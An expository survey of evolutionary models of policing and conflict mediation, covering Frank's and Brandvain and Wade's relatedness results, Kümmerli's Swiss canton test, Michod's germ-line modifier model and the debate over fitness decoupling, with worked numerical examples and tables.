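Brandvain and Wade (2007), in *The evolution of competition and policing*, argue that Frank's condition makes relatedness appear to work against policing because it mixes up two effects. They kept Frank's fitness formula but replaced his general traits with explicit genes. One gene with two alleles sets competitiveness and another sets policing, and each copy of an allele adds a fixed amount. Siblings compete and police within their own family, then disperse and mate at random. Brandvain and Wade compared families of full siblings, where r is 1/2, with families of half-siblings, where r is 1/4. For each, they divided the change per generation into a part between families and a part within them.

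The results matched Frank's. Without policing, competitiveness settled at 1/2 among full siblings and 3/4 among half-siblings. In each case, a rare policing allele of small effect could then spread only if c was below that value.

If competitiveness z is instead the same in both kinds of family, policing can begin when c < r·z/(1 − z), which is easier to meet when r is higher. With z = 0.6, c can be as high as 0.75 among full siblings but only 0.375 among half-siblings. Selection between families in favour of policing is about twice as strong among full siblings. Relatedness helps the policing gene directly, because more of the benefit goes to other carriers. It hinders the gene indirectly, because close relatives compete less and so leave less competition for policing to suppress. Substituting z = 1 − r into the condition gives c < 1 − r again, so the indirect effect outweighs the direct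 one in the long run.

Brandvain and Wade conclude that policing is a different mechanism from altruism but evolves by the same process, selection between groups of relatives, and so is not a new class of evolutionary explanation. Ågren and colleagues instead emphasize enforcement, which they argue often maintains cooperation between unrelated partners, such as a host and its microbes, where there can be no sacrifice for kin. Some of this disagreement is about words. Because r includes the actor, policing can spread even among strangers by benefiting the police themselves, whether or not we call that kin selection.

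In the genetic model, unlike in Frank's, populations can stop far short of his endpoint. For many combinations of parameter values, two alleles persist together, so that police live with civilians who contribute nothing to policing, or fierce competitors live with milder ones. For example, if competitiveness stays at 0.6 and c is 0.5, full siblings settle at an average policing level of about 0.22, and half-siblings do not police at all. Selection also creates no association between the two genes, so the fiercest competitors are as likely as milder ones to be police, which fits Frank's double standard.

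New mutations can upset such a mixture and move the population towards Frank's endpoint, but only if they arise in the right order. An allele for more policing may disappear if it arises before competitiveness has risen enough to make it worthwhile. Brandvain and Wade estimate that the process takes on the order of the inverse square of the mutation rate, in generations. If suitable mutations arise once in 100,000 gene copies, that is ten billion generations, and they doubt that many species last long enough. A large population produces more mutants per generation and might reach the endpoint sooner. Even so, the endpoint poorly predicts the state of any particular species, and finding a species with some policing and some free riders is not evidence against the model.

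### What if the cost does not shrink?

The most surprising row in the table of relatedness above is the one for 100 strangers. When a single member puts a little effort into policing, the group's average level of policing rises by only 0.001, yet the gene for policing spreads. This happens because the effort reduces the member's fitness by a percentage. When selfishness has reduced everyone's fitness to 0.01, a 2 per cent reduction is a loss of only 0.0002, which is smaller than the gain of about 0.001.

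El Mouden, West and Gardner (2010), in *The enforcement of cooperation by policing*, questioned Frank's assumption that members lose less fitness by policing as selfishness rises. They kept his framework and relaxed its assumptions one at a time. Without this one, selection favoured policing only at intermediate relatedness.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose policing with effort a costs a fixed amount, ca, however poor the group is. The group's gain is still ra(1 − r), so policing begins only if c < r(1 − r).

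| Relatedness | Highest cost at which policing can begin, if the cost is a share of fitness | Highest cost, if the cost is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

Close relatives still have little need for policing, but distant relatives now have trouble sustaining it, because a policing member gets back too little of what it adds. Frank's ostracism model relies on the same reduction in cost, because the cost of ostracism is a share of the first-period payoff, which is small when most members are selfish. With d = 0.5, K = 1 and r = 0.01, his condition allows costs of up to 0.98, whereas the limit would be about 0.02 if the cost were fixed.

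Which version is right depends on the organism. A starving animal may lose less fitness in absolute terms by fighting, as Frank's formula implies, but an injury may also harm it more. The choice matters because Frank's claim that policing spreads most easily among strangers depends on it.

El Mouden and colleagues also dropped the assumption that policing repairs all the damage done by selfishness. Fencing off a greedy neighbour's sheep, for example, does not bring back the grass they have already eaten. Without that assumption, full policing cannot evolve. If it did, competing would gain a member nothing and still harm its group, so competition would die out. Members who put less effort into policing would then do better, because there would be no competition left to suppress.

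Finally, they looked at where the extra offspring go, using a simple open model and an island model, which is a closed model of groups linked by migration. If many offspring stay at home, they compete with one another for the same places, so a group gains less from being more productive. Large groups and strong competition among kin both worked against policing.

Policing also persisted under conditions in which it could not have started, and the same happens in the simplified calculation. With r = 0.1 and a fixed cost of 0.2, a rare policing gene disappears because the cost is above the limit of 0.09. But if policing had already risen above about 0.61, members would have become so competitive that suppressing them was worth the cost, and policing would keep rising. El Mouden and colleagues conclude that policing may be harder to evolve than biologists had thought.

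### A test on Swiss cantons

Frank's theory makes predictions about human societies if something can stand in for relatedness. *A Test of Evolutionary Policing Theory with Data from Human Societies* (Kümmerli 2011) applies the theory to the 26 cantons of Switzerland, which run their own police forces but share a federal criminal code. Kümmerli measured defection by recorded crimes per resident and policing by spending per resident. He used an index of similarity in place of relatedness. The index is higher in cantons with fewer residents and a smaller proportion of foreigners. He reasoned that people evolved in small groups of relatives and may still respond to cues of similarity, even where relatedness is now low.

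Crime and police spending differ widely between cantons. Geneva recorded about 141 crimes per 1,000 residents in 2009 and spent about 790 francs per resident on its police in 2008. Appenzell Innerrhoden, with fewer than 16,000 people, recorded 27 crimes per 1,000 residents and spent about 240 francs per resident.

| Prediction | 2005 | 2007 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More similarity, less crime (holding policing constant) | −0.56 | −0.71 | −0.81 |
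| More similarity, less policing | −0.59 | −0.53 | −0.54 |
| More policing, less crime | +0.77 | +0.74 | +0.70 |

The table gives correlations, which run from −1 to +1. The first two predictions held in all three years. The third failed, since cantons that spent more on police had more crime. Economists know this problem well. It arises because crime leads governments to hire police. Kümmerli therefore compared changes in spending and crime between 2005 and 2007. In the 16 cantons that raised spending, crime fell by an average of 3.6 per 1,000 residents, and in the six that cut it, crime rose by an average of 1.8. The correlation between the two changes was −0.44 (P = 0.04). He reported full support for all three predictions.

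That is too generous, because the rise in the six cantons that cut spending was smaller than its own margin of error (1.8 ± 2.3) and the result relies on a single two-year interval. Similarity is also a doubtful stand-in for r. If the canton is the group, relatedness among unrelated residents is 1/n, which is practically zero in both Geneva and Appenzell, so Frank's model predicts no difference between them. The index may largely measure how urban a canton is, and cities can have more crime for reasons unrelated to how alike their residents are. Kümmerli himself offers another explanation, that people in small, homogeneous cantons expect to meet again and care more about their reputations.

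The cantons fund their police through taxes, which is even further from the model. A resident cannot easily enjoy the protection while leaving others to pay, so the second-order free-rider problem largely disappears. Kümmerli warns that correlations like his cannot establish causes. He proposes a laboratory experiment that would vary how similar the players are and measure how much they cooperate and police each other.

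## How can a modifier gene spread by shifting selection to the group?

In Frank's model each member has its own level of policing, so members that police less leave more offspring than their group-mates. A body that grows from a single cell avoids this problem. If the founding cell carries a gene for policing, all its descendants carry it too, so no cell benefits from policing without contributing to it. The gene then competes only with genes in other bodies.

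The evolutionary biologist Richard Michod began building models on this basis in 1996 to explain how groups of cells became organisms. *Transitions in individuality* (Michod and Roze, 1997) presents the two-gene version. One gene determines whether a cell cooperates or defects. The other, a modifier gene, changes how the group develops and therefore how cooperating and defecting affect fitness.

### The model

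Each group starts from one cell, the propagule. It grows by cell division and then releases propagules of its own. Cells carry one copy of each gene. Cooperators benefit the group but divide more slowly than defectors. Four quantities determine what happens:

- μ is the chance that a cooperator mutates into a defector at each cell division. The model ignores mutation in the other direction, because a cell can lose a complex trait far more easily than gain one.
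- b is the number of times a defector divides while a cooperator divides once. It has nothing to do with the b in Hamilton's rule.
- t is the time available for development, counted in cooperator divisions.
- β is the benefit of cooperation to the group.

A group's fitness is the number of its cells plus β times the number of its cooperators. A group that starts from a defector contains only defectors. Michod (1997), in *Cooperation and Conflict in the Evolution of Individuality. I*, gives the contents of a group that starts from a cooperator:

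**cooperators = 2ᵗ(1 − μ)ᵗ**

**defectors = the sum, for x from 1 to t, of 2ˣ(1 − μ)ˣ⁻¹ · μ · 2^(b(t − x))**

Each term of the sum counts the cells that mutate at division x and the descendants they leave in the time that remains.

### One generation in numbers

The best-known run of the model uses μ = 0.003, b = 1.1, t = 40 and β = 30. The formulas then give the following values, with cell numbers and fitness in trillions.

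1. A defector's descendants divide 44 times and produce a group of 17.6 trillion cells, so its fitness is 17.6.
2. A cooperator's descendants divide 40 times. Without mutation there would be 1.10 trillion of them. About 11 per cent of the cell lines mutate on the way, which leaves 0.975 trillion cooperators.
3. The mutants divide faster, and those that arose early leave many descendants. They number 0.667 trillion, or 41 per cent of the adult group.
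4. This group's fitness is 1.64 + 30 × 0.975, or 30.9, which is 76 per cent higher than the defectors' 17.6.
5. Only 59 per cent of its propagules are cooperators. A cooperator therefore leaves 18.3 cooperators, and a defector leaves 17.6 defectors.

Cooperators increase only to about 6 per cent of all founding cells. At that point, the average fitness of the population has reached 18.3 and mutation destroys cooperators as fast as selection between groups adds them, a state called mutation–selection balance.

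The benefit β has to be large because the defectors' group is 16 times as large as a pure group of cooperators would be. For cooperation to persist, β must exceed 15 without mutation and about 28.7 with it, so the run, with β at 30, starts close to the point where cooperation fails. If b were 1.11 instead of 1.1, a cooperator would leave 73 cooperators for every 100 defectors that a defector leaves, and cooperation would disappear. Michod compares the defectors' advantage to compound interest because it builds up at every division, whereas the benefit of cooperation comes only once, in the adult. He adds that biologists have observed differences of 30 per cent in the division rates of some plant cells.

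### From a loose group to an organism

The modifier gene also has two alleles, an ordinary one that leaves development unchanged and a modifier allele that changes it. Michod lists four possible equilibria for the population in *Multi-level selection of the individual organism*.

| State | Cooperate/defect gene | Modifier allele | Michod's interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All defectors | Absent | Single cells, no organism |
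| 2 | All defectors | In every cell | Never stable |
| 3 | Cooperators and defectors | Absent | A loose group of cooperating cells, or proto-organism |
| 4 | Cooperators and defectors | In every cell | An organism, with functions that limit conflict among its cells |

The 6 per cent balance is state 3. Michod is interested in the transition from state 3 to state 4, which in the published run is caused by a modifier that creates a germ line. One cell separates from the rest at the first division, and its line goes through 35 fewer divisions than the body cells. The line produces about 32 cells, and only these produce the propagules. Michod and Roze counted these cells as the organism's loss from having a germ line, which is negligible when the total is 1.64 trillion cells.

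Let p be the share of cooperators among the propagules of a group that started from a cooperator. Without a germ line, p is 0.59. A germ line raises it to 0.98 because its cells divide only five times, which leaves little time for mutants to arise or multiply.

At state 3, a cooperator's group has a fitness of 30.9 and passes on its cooperation with p = 0.59. The product, 18.3, equals the population's average fitness. A cooperator that also carries the modifier leaves 30.9 × 0.98, or 30.4, cooperators like itself, so its line grows by about 65 per cent a generation. The modifier does not help a defector, because all of a defector's propagules are defectors however few times the germ line divides. A defector line with the modifier shrinks by about 4 per cent a generation.

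The modifier allele thus spreads by being inherited together with the cooperate allele, a process geneticists call hitchhiking. Cooperators are the fitter type even though they make up only 6 per cent of the population. Mutation removes some of them in every generation and never restores them, so at equilibrium their groups have to do better than the defectors' groups to make up the loss.

### What happened in the run

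Michod reports that cooperators in this run rise from near zero to more than 90 per cent of founding cells within about 60 generations, while the modifier sweeps through the population. The heritability of group fitness, measured by how strongly the fitness of offspring groups follows that of their parent groups, rises from about 0.6 to close to 1.

The formulas give almost the same figures, with cooperators at 6 per cent before the transition and 96 per cent after it. Groups that start from defectors have only defector offspring. Groups that start from cooperators produce a proportion p of offspring like themselves, and the rest have the defectors' fitness. The heritability of group fitness in this model therefore equals p, which rises from 0.59 to 0.98 for the same reason that the modifier spreads.

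The multilevel Price equation divides the change in the share of cooperators into two parts. The middle row assumes that every cell already has the modifier and that cooperators are at 50 per cent.

| Stage | Between-group term | Within-group term | Change in cooperators' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 3, cooperators at 6% | 0.039 | −0.039 | 0 |
| In transition, cooperators at 50% | 0.137 | −0.011 | +0.126 |
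| State 4, cooperators at 96% | 0.017 | −0.017 | 0 |

Selection between groups outweighs change within them only during the transition. Michod describes this excess as the force that drives the modifier into the population, but the equation doesn't show that. Its two terms must add up to the change in the share of cooperators, so the first will exceed the second whenever cooperators increase for any reason. The between-group term is smaller at the end than at the start, because few defector groups remain to select against. The lasting change is in p, which determines how much of a group's success its offspring groups inherit.

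Paul Rainey and Silvia De Monte objected in 2014 that multilevel selection theory describes populations before and after the transition to multicellular life without explaining how selection moves from cells to groups. Michod agrees that the heritability of group traits needs an explanation, but thinks the criticism does not apply to models in which modifiers evolve over time. He is right that the rise in heritability is a result of the run rather than an assumption. But the run does assume that groups already grow from a propagule and release propagules of their own, so heritability starts at 0.6. The model shows how inheritance between groups becomes more reliable, but does not explain how groups first came to have offspring.

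When p is close to 1, a group's success hardly depends on which of its cells divide fastest. Michod calls this the decoupling of group fitness from cell fitness, a claim that some dispute.

### The kinds of mediator

A modifier can act on any of the model's quantities. The last column gives p for a few examples, all using the values from the run above.

| Mediator | What it changes | What it costs | p |
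|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Nothing | 0.59 |
| Early germ line | Reproductive cells divide 5 times instead of 40 | Cells that no longer work for the body | 0.98 |
| Policing of defectors | b falls from 1.1 to 1.05 | Part of β | 0.78 |
| Lower mutation rate | μ falls by half | Slower or more elaborate copying of DNA | 0.75 |
| Programmed cell death | Mutants divide at half their former rate | Part of β | 0.99 |
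| Founding by one cell | The number of cells in a propagule | More divisions to reach a given size | Already assumed |
| Fixed adult size | Defectors' groups can't outgrow the others | Any advantage of growing larger | 0.59 |

Policing here differs from policing in Frank's model. The cells that police spend time and energy monitoring others, and the model subtracts this from the benefit β that the whole group receives. The modifier does not mutate, so either all cells in a group carry it or none do, and there are no second-order free riders. In the example, policing that halved the defectors' advantage would spread even if it cut β from 30 to 23.

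Programmed cell death is a built-in process by which a cell kills itself. Animals use it to hold back cancerous cells, for example. Michod and Nedelcu, in *Cooperation and conflict during the unicellular–multicellular and prokaryotic–eukaryotic transitions*, modelled it as a modifier that slows the division of mutants. They used smaller groups (t = 20) and a benefit of 3. The modifier could spread when it reduced that benefit by around 0.1, provided the mutants' division rate lay in a suitable range. They also examined imperfect versions, since the first cell-death response is unlikely to have stopped every mutant.

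A fixed adult size removes one of the two advantages that defectors gain by dividing faster. They still take a larger share of their group, but the groups they start no longer grow larger than others. If all adult groups in the example were the same size, with their composition unchanged, the benefit needed to keep cooperators in the population would fall from about 29 to just over 1. This suggests that much of the difficulty in this run comes from letting groups grow without limit. Michod notes that this kind of indeterminate growth best fits plants and clonal invertebrates.

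Biologists disagree about how well founding each group from a single cell limits conflict on its own. Hochberg, Rankin and Taborsky report that Grosberg and Strathmann consider development from one cell perhaps the most important limit on conflict. John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry likewise argued that high relatedness among cells makes organisms possible. A single founder initially puts nearly all of a cooperator's descendants in the same group, and it makes each defector propagule found its own group, where selection between groups can act against it. Yet in the run above, every group starts from one cell and cooperators still make up only 6 per cent. With b = 1.05 and β = 2, Michod found that groups with one copy of each gene could maintain high cooperation up to about a billion cells, beyond which it fell sharply. The answer depends on b and group size, and a single founder may be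 enough if the group is small or mutants have little advantage.

Michod and Roze went further in *Cooperation and conflict in the evolution of multicellularity* (2001), arguing that a group of cooperating cells needs adaptations that regulate conflict, as well as common descent, to be an organism. This claim is partly a matter of definition, but the run gives it some support.

Michod and Nedelcu (2003), in *On the Reorganization of Fitness During Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality*, also identify conflict mediators within cells. They include chromosomes, because genes on the same chromosome have the same prospects, and the inheritance of mitochondria and similar structures from only one parent, which prevents lines from two parents from competing inside a cell. They propose that germ lines evolve in two steps. First, some cells take on work that helps the group survive, such as swimming,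 and divide more slowly as a result. Then a modifier splits the group into reproductive cells and body cells.

### What a germ line costs an alga

The germ line reduced group fitness only negligibly in the run because Michod and Roze counted only its 32 cells as lost to the body. Michod, Nedelcu and Roze (2003), in *Cooperation and conflict in the evolution of individuality IV*, compared two ways to count the lost cells. A group's fitness is proportional to the number of its working cells, multiplied by 1 plus β times the share of cooperators among them. Under the first method, the group loses as many working cells as the final number of germ cells. Under the second, it loses all the body cells that the germ line's founders would have produced if they had stayed in the body.

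The best time for a group to form its germ line depends on this choice. Under the first method, the best germ line is a single cell that leaves at the first division and never divides again. Under the second, leaving that early would remove half the body. Waiting longer removes fewer body cells but gives mutants more time to build up, so the best time is partway through development.

They applied the second method to *Volvox carteri*, a green alga that lives as a hollow ball of cells. After nine divisions, its embryo sets aside 16 reproductive cells, which stop dividing. The other cells complete 12 divisions and form 3,968 swimming cells, which never reproduce. If every cell had divided 12 times, there would be 4,096 swimming cells, so setting aside the germ line reduces their number by 128, or about 3 per cent.

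The germ line is favoured if three fewer divisions reduce the loss from mutation by more than the germ line's own disadvantage. With μ = 0.003 and b = 1.2, the formulas above give 8.1 per cent defectors after 12 divisions and 4.9 per cent after nine, a reduction just large enough to offset that disadvantage. If mutants had no advantage, the reduction would be less than 1 percentage point. This agrees with Michod and colleagues' result that at this mutation rate such a germ line evolves only when b approaches 1.2.

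They found some support in mutant algae whose swimming cells lose their flagella, grow and turn into reproductive cells. Colonies of these mutants can't stay near the light for as long as they should. The mutants arise quite often and do better than normal algae in the laboratory, where swimming matters less, but they have no established populations in nature. This evidence shows that selfish mutants of the right kind exist, but not that b is anywhere near 1.2.

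Michod and colleagues also calculated from the model that a germ line founded by a single cell should evolve more easily than the one the alga has, but this prediction failed. A cell set apart after five divisions could divide four more times and give the same 16 reproductive cells, with the same 3,968 swimming cells and the same total number of divisions. The single founder would act as a second bottleneck, usually excluding from the germ line any mutants that had built up among the first 32 cells.

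Their explanation is that cells of *Volvox carteri* do not grow between divisions, so each division makes them smaller, and a cell becomes reproductive only if it stays above about 8 micrometres. The alga keeps 16 cells large enough by dividing them unequally. This explanation seems plausible, but it comes from the cell biology of one species, which limits how far the model can explain the form of a real germ line.

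### The reduction principle

Some of these results follow from the reduction principle in population genetics, which Marcus Feldman and Uri Liberman stated in general form in 1986. In a large population where constant selection has reached a balance with mutation, recombination or migration, a rare modifier with no direct effect on fitness will spread if it reduces the rate of the process that works against selection.

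The two-gene model meets these conditions better than one might expect. Groups don't affect one another, so a group's fitness depends only on its founder, and selection between groups is constant. The parameter p summarizes everything that happens inside a group. At the group level, 1 − p is a mutation rate from cooperator to defector, which competition among cells has raised from 11 to 41 per cent. As Frank observed, selection at one level looks like faulty copying at the level above. A conflict mediator that does not itself lower fitness is a modifier that reduces this rate, so the principle implies that it will spread.

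Michod and Nedelcu found that modifiers for cell death could spread even when the mutants were not selfish, dividing more slowly than normal cells and also harming the group. The same principle explains this, because such mutants still lower p and removing them is therefore beneficial, but the modifier must reduce fitness less than it could if the mutants were selfish. Michod and Nedelcu also found that selection favors a lower mutation rate under most conditions, and they suspect that this is partly why modern microbes have low rates.

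### When a modifier fails

Real mediators usually have a cost, which the principle does not cover. Suppose that a modifier lowers the fitness of every group that carries it by a fraction s, and raises p to p′. If the two genes always stay together, it spreads when

**(1 − s)·p′ > p**

In the run, the germ line could spread at any cost below 40 per cent. That limit depends almost entirely on the mutation rate, μ. The table varies only μ and keeps the run's other values.

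| Mutation rate per division | Defectors among propagules without a germ line | With a germ line | Highest cost at which the germ line spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 41% | 1.7% | 40% |
| 0.001 | 18% | 0.6% | 17% |
| 0.0001 | 2.1% | 0.06% | 2% |
| 0.00001 | 0.2% | 0.006% | 0.2% |

With little mutation there is little conflict to prevent, and even a mediator that reduces fitness only slightly gives no net benefit, so the value of 0.003 is important. It is roughly the mutation rate of a microbe's whole genome per division, but the model applies it to one gene that represents all the genes on which cooperation depends. Michod and colleagues call this "clearly a leap". Single genes in modern organisms mutate at rates several orders of magnitude lower, though Michod argues that many such genes together would have a similar effect and that rates were higher when the first organisms evolved.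 Both arguments are reasonable, but nobody can measure the mutation rate of the first organisms.

Recombination can also hinder the modifier's spread. If propagules from different groups fuse and exchange genes, the modifier and the cooperate allele may end up in different cells. At state 3, 94 per cent of the possible partners are defectors, so an exchange usually moves the modifier into a line where it is useless. Adding this step to the model, with the run's other values, gives the following results.

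| Chance that the two genes separate | Growth of a rare modifier per generation | Highest cost at which it spreads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | 40% |
| 0.2 | 35% | 26% |
| 0.5 (genes on different chromosomes) | 5% | 5% |

As the reduction principle suggests, recombination alone does not stop the modifier from spreading, but it greatly reduces the fitness loss the modifier can cause and still spread. The published calculations for *Volvox* assume no recombination, the condition under which a germ line evolves most easily. That assumption is defensible for an alga that mostly reproduces asexually, but less so for most animals.

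A modifier also fails to spread if no cooperators remain for it to be associated with. In Michod and Nedelcu's study of cell death, the equilibrium share of cooperators fell as b rose, reaching zero at about b = 1.07. Beyond that point, groups with the cell-death modifier consisted only of defectors. Their cells divided more slowly, so the modifier made these groups smaller than other groups of defectors and gave them no benefit. Conflict therefore favours mediators only up to the point where it eliminates cooperation.

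That limit changes once a mediator is in place. In the germ-line run, cooperators without the modifier disappear at b = 1.11, but if every cell carries the modifier when b reaches that value, cooperators settle at about 93 per cent of founding cells. Michod's organisms can persist under a level of conflict in which they could not have formed, much as Frank's policing can persist at a cost that would have kept it from starting.

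## What does it mean for a group's fitness to be decoupled from its members' fitness?

When the germ-line modifier spread in Michod's run, average group fitness rose from 18.3 to about 30.4, while the average division rate of founding cells fell from about 1.09 to 1.00 as cooperators replaced the faster-dividing defectors. Michod calls such a divergence fitness decoupling, and other biologists have taken it as a sign that a transition is complete. Biologists have used the term in different senses, however, and some now think it does more harm than good.

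### Counting cells or counting groups

Suppose one group sends out 1,000 cells, which form two new groups, and another sends out 600 cells, which form six. The first group is fitter if we count offspring cells, and the second is fitter if we count offspring groups. In 1988 Damuth and Heisler used this distinction to separate two types of multilevel selection. In type 1, a group's fitness is the average or sum of its members' fitness. In type 2, it is the group's own survival and production of offspring groups. Rainey and Kerr point out in *Cheats as first propagules* that the number of cells in those offspring groups doesn't matter under type 2.

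Okasha described a transition in individuality as a shift from type 1 to type 2 multilevel selection. Group fitness starts out as the average of the members' fitness, then becomes only proportional to that average, and finally stops being proportional to it.

In the modifier run, however, the two counts agree, because each propagule founds its own group. Michod still describes the run as a transition from type 1 to type 2, because a germ cell survives badly on its own and a body cell can't reproduce, yet the group they form does well. The group's fitness is then no longer the average of what its cells would achieve alone. His use of the two types therefore depends on the fitness the cells would have alone, which nobody observes while the group is intact.

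### The fitness a cell would have alone

Shelton and Michod call that quantity counterfactual fitness. They calculated it for small clonal algal colonies. Each cell has one trait, the share of its resources it puts into growth. Cells that put more into growth divide faster but die more often, so a solitary cell does best with an intermediate value. They then assume that cells in larger colonies die less often, which changes the optimal value. As selection moves the cells towards the new value, they become better suited to living in a colony but worse at living alone, so their counterfactual fitness falls.

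The cells' actual fitness does not fall. A clonal colony that leaves twice as many colonies also leaves twice as many cells, and Shelton and Michod state that colony fitness and cell fitness are equal in this model.

The comparison with solitary life also gives another way to divide selection between levels. This method attributes to individuals whatever change would have happened without any effect of the group, and to the group only what remains. In the fast deer example, it attributes nothing to the herds. Adding Okasha's tiny herd benefit raises the group's part only to 0.00009, so there is no jump.

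The method assumes that only group selection can make a cell worse at living alone, and Shelton and Michod exclude the effects of chance and linked genes so that this holds. In real organisms the assumption may often be false. After a cell line has lived in groups for thousands of generations, mutation alone can destroy abilities it no longer uses. Its counterfactual fitness would then be low because selection had stopped maintaining those abilities, even if there had been no selection between groups.

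Measurement is also difficult. Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues (2022), in *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality*, mention two possible proxies: shaking the culture so that groups can't form, or engineering cells that lack the mutations for forming groups. Nobody has yet established how good either proxy is.

### How two cells that fail alone can succeed together

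*The group covariance effect and fitness trade-offs during evolutionary transitions in individuality* (Michod, 2006) expresses the idea in a simple formula. Let v be a cell's viability (its ability to survive) and f its fecundity (its ability to reproduce). A solitary cell needs both, so its fitness is v·f. A group can pool them, so its viability is the average v of its cells and its fecundity is their average f.

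1. The average fitness of the cells on their own is E(v·f).
2. By the definition of covariance, E(v·f) = E(v)·E(f) + Cov(v, f).
3. The group's fitness is E(v)·E(f). Rearranging step 2 gives

   **group fitness = average cell fitness − Cov(v, f)**

In a pair of extreme specialists, one cell has v = 1 and f = 0, so it survives but never reproduces. The other has v = 0 and f = 1, so it could reproduce but dies first. Each has a fitness of 0 alone. Their average viability and average fecundity are both 0.5, so the pair's fitness is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The covariance between viability and fecundity is −0.25, and subtracting it from the average cell fitness of 0 gives the same 0.25.

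This shows that a group can do well when its cells would all fail alone, but not that specialising raises the group's fitness. That depends on the v and f an unspecialised cell could achieve. If the trade-off is a straight line, with v and f always adding up to 1, a generalist has 0.5 of each, and a pair of generalists scores 0.25, the same as a pair of specialists.

| Shape of the trade-off | A generalist's v and f | Pair of generalists | Pair of specialists |
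|---|---|---|---|
| Convex (generalists do poorly at both) | 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Straight line | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Concave (generalists do well at both) | 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.25 |

The group gains by specialising only in the convex case. In the straight-line case, counterfactual fitness falls from 0.25 to 0 but the group is no better off, so a fall in counterfactual fitness alone is not evidence of group-level progress.

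Some experimental evidence supports convexity. *The evolution of convex trade-offs enables the transition towards multicellularity* describes ten lines of the single-celled alga *Chlamydomonas reinhardtii* that lived with rotifers, tiny animals that prey on them. Within 500 generations the algae had evolved heritable growth in groups, with a convex trade-off between survival and reproduction. Specialists should do well under such a trade-off, although the groups had not yet evolved any.

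The formula also assumes that cells share completely. *Topological constraints in early multicellularity favor reproductive division of labor* notes that one cell can keep another alive, as companion cells do in plants, but no cell can lend another its ability to divide. Two cells can't each grow half of what division requires and then combine the halves. The formula still holds if cells share only viability, because a germ cell that receives the group's average viability still has all of its own fecundity. If cells share only half of their viability, though, only half of the covariance counts, and the pair of specialists scores 0.125. That is still more than generalists score in the convex case, but half of what generalists score on the straight line.

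### Can the two fitnesses ever come apart?

Bourrat and colleagues argue that a group's fitness can't be decoupled from its members' fitness, provided that biologists count cells and groups over the same events. Their model follows groups as they grow, shrink, die and release single cells that found new groups. In a small invented example, a new group is a single cell that may grow into a pair, and pairs release single cells without shrinking. A mutant strain grows more slowly inside its groups, but its pairs live longer and release more cells.

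| Per time step | Original strain | Mutant strain |
|---|---|---|
| Single cells that become pairs | 50% | 20% |
| Pairs that survive | 80% | 90% |
| Single cells released per pair | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Growth in cell number inside a new group | 50% | 20% |
| Growth in the number of groups | 30% | 40% |
| Growth in the number of all cells | 30% | 40% |

The last row gives cell growth including the effects of groups dying and founding new ones, and it matches the fifth row exactly. In the original strain, for example, 100 single cells and 100 pairs become 130 of each, so both groups and cells increase by 30 per cent. The fourth row leaves out these effects, so comparing it with the fifth suggests decoupling, since cell growth has fallen and group growth has risen.

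Bourrat and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the mix of group sizes stabilizes. An exception would require groups to grow without limit, because only then could cells multiply forever while the number of groups stayed constant.

The proof covers populations of genetically uniform cells, without cheats. Conflict mediators matter only when cheats are possible, so the result has little direct bearing on them. Cells and groups can grow at the same overall rate whether cheats are taking over every group or policing is holding them back.

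There is less disagreement about the arithmetic than the papers' titles suggest. Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher of biology, and Bourrat objected to the claim that cells' fitness inside a colony falls to zero. Shelton and Michod replied that this claim was never part of the models, in which a cell's fitness was always the fitness it would have alone. They admit that Michod caused some of the confusion in 2005 by writing as if cells in a colony actually had that fitness, when he meant that they would have it if they were alone.

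The remaining dispute is about the word "transfer". Michod has often written that fitness moves from the cells to the group during a transition. Bourrat and colleagues object that actual fitness can't move between levels where it is always equal, and that counterfactual fitness is hypothetical, so there is nothing to move. Answering an earlier form of this objection, Michod accepts that the word may wrongly suggest a fixed quantity, but he defends it for altruism, which lowers the cell's fitness and raises the group's. But the loss and the gain can differ greatly in size. A cooperator that gives up 1 unit of fitness so that its group gains 5 has not transferred anything, and the covariance formula explains the group's success without the metaphor.

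### Breaking a trade-off

Bourrat and colleagues prefer to track traits rather than fitness. One of their examples is a yeast that evolves to grow in snowflake-shaped clusters. Round cells do best alone, while elongated cells pack better into a cluster. As clustered cells become longer, their fitness outside the cluster falls, but this fall does not contribute to the change. The clusters would have evolved in the same way if long cells had also been better at living alone.

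In their account a transition has three phases.

1. Cells begin to form groups, through a mutation or a change in the environment.
2. Selection adjusts the cells' traits to life in groups. The old trade-offs still hold, so cells that help the group survive grow more slowly, for instance. Biologists see apparent decoupling in this phase.
3. Rare mutations break the trade-off, and both traits improve together.

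In a simulation of the last two phases, mutations affected survival and growth with a correlation of −0.9. Most mutations that improved one trait therefore harmed the other, but a few improved both. The population first moved quickly along the trade-off and then slowly away from it. Counterfactual fitness fell only in the fast phase, so a biologist who used its decline to track the transition would miss the slow phase.

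A natural example comes from cyanobacteria, which get energy from light and can also take nitrogen from the air. The oxygen that photosynthesis releases disables the enzyme that captures nitrogen. Single-celled species avoid the problem by capturing nitrogen at night. In filaments of *Anabaena oscillarioides*, some cells only capture nitrogen and exchange it for the carbon products of the others, so the filament as a whole does well at both photosynthesis and nitrogen capture.

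This example is closer to Michod's theory than the dispute implies. Each *Anabaena* cell still faces the trade-off, but the filament escapes it because some cells are good at one task and others at the other, which is the negative covariance in his formula. Michod wrote in 2006 that the covariance effect lets groups break through the constraints on their members. Trade-off breaking is a broader idea, since it also covers mutations that improve every cell, but it is less specific to transitions. Bourrat and colleagues acknowledge that it also happens in the evolution of body plans, so it can mark a transition only where groups have already formed.

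### Where the first group offspring came from

Rainey and Kerr credit Michod and Nedelcu with a seminal insight, the idea of decoupling, but they think the mechanism is unclear. They object that the groups in Michod's model can already reproduce. They argue that natural selection can't easily explain this ability, because selection between groups requires groups that reproduce.

Michod replies that the groups in his model don't reproduce in the full sense before the modifier arrives. Some merely produce more propagules because they contain more cooperators. The modifier changes how groups develop so that offspring groups resemble their parents, and he defines reproduction by this resemblance. His reply answers Rainey and Kerr's objection only if one accepts that definition, since they ask how the cycle of groups and propagules began.

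He has answered several related objections:

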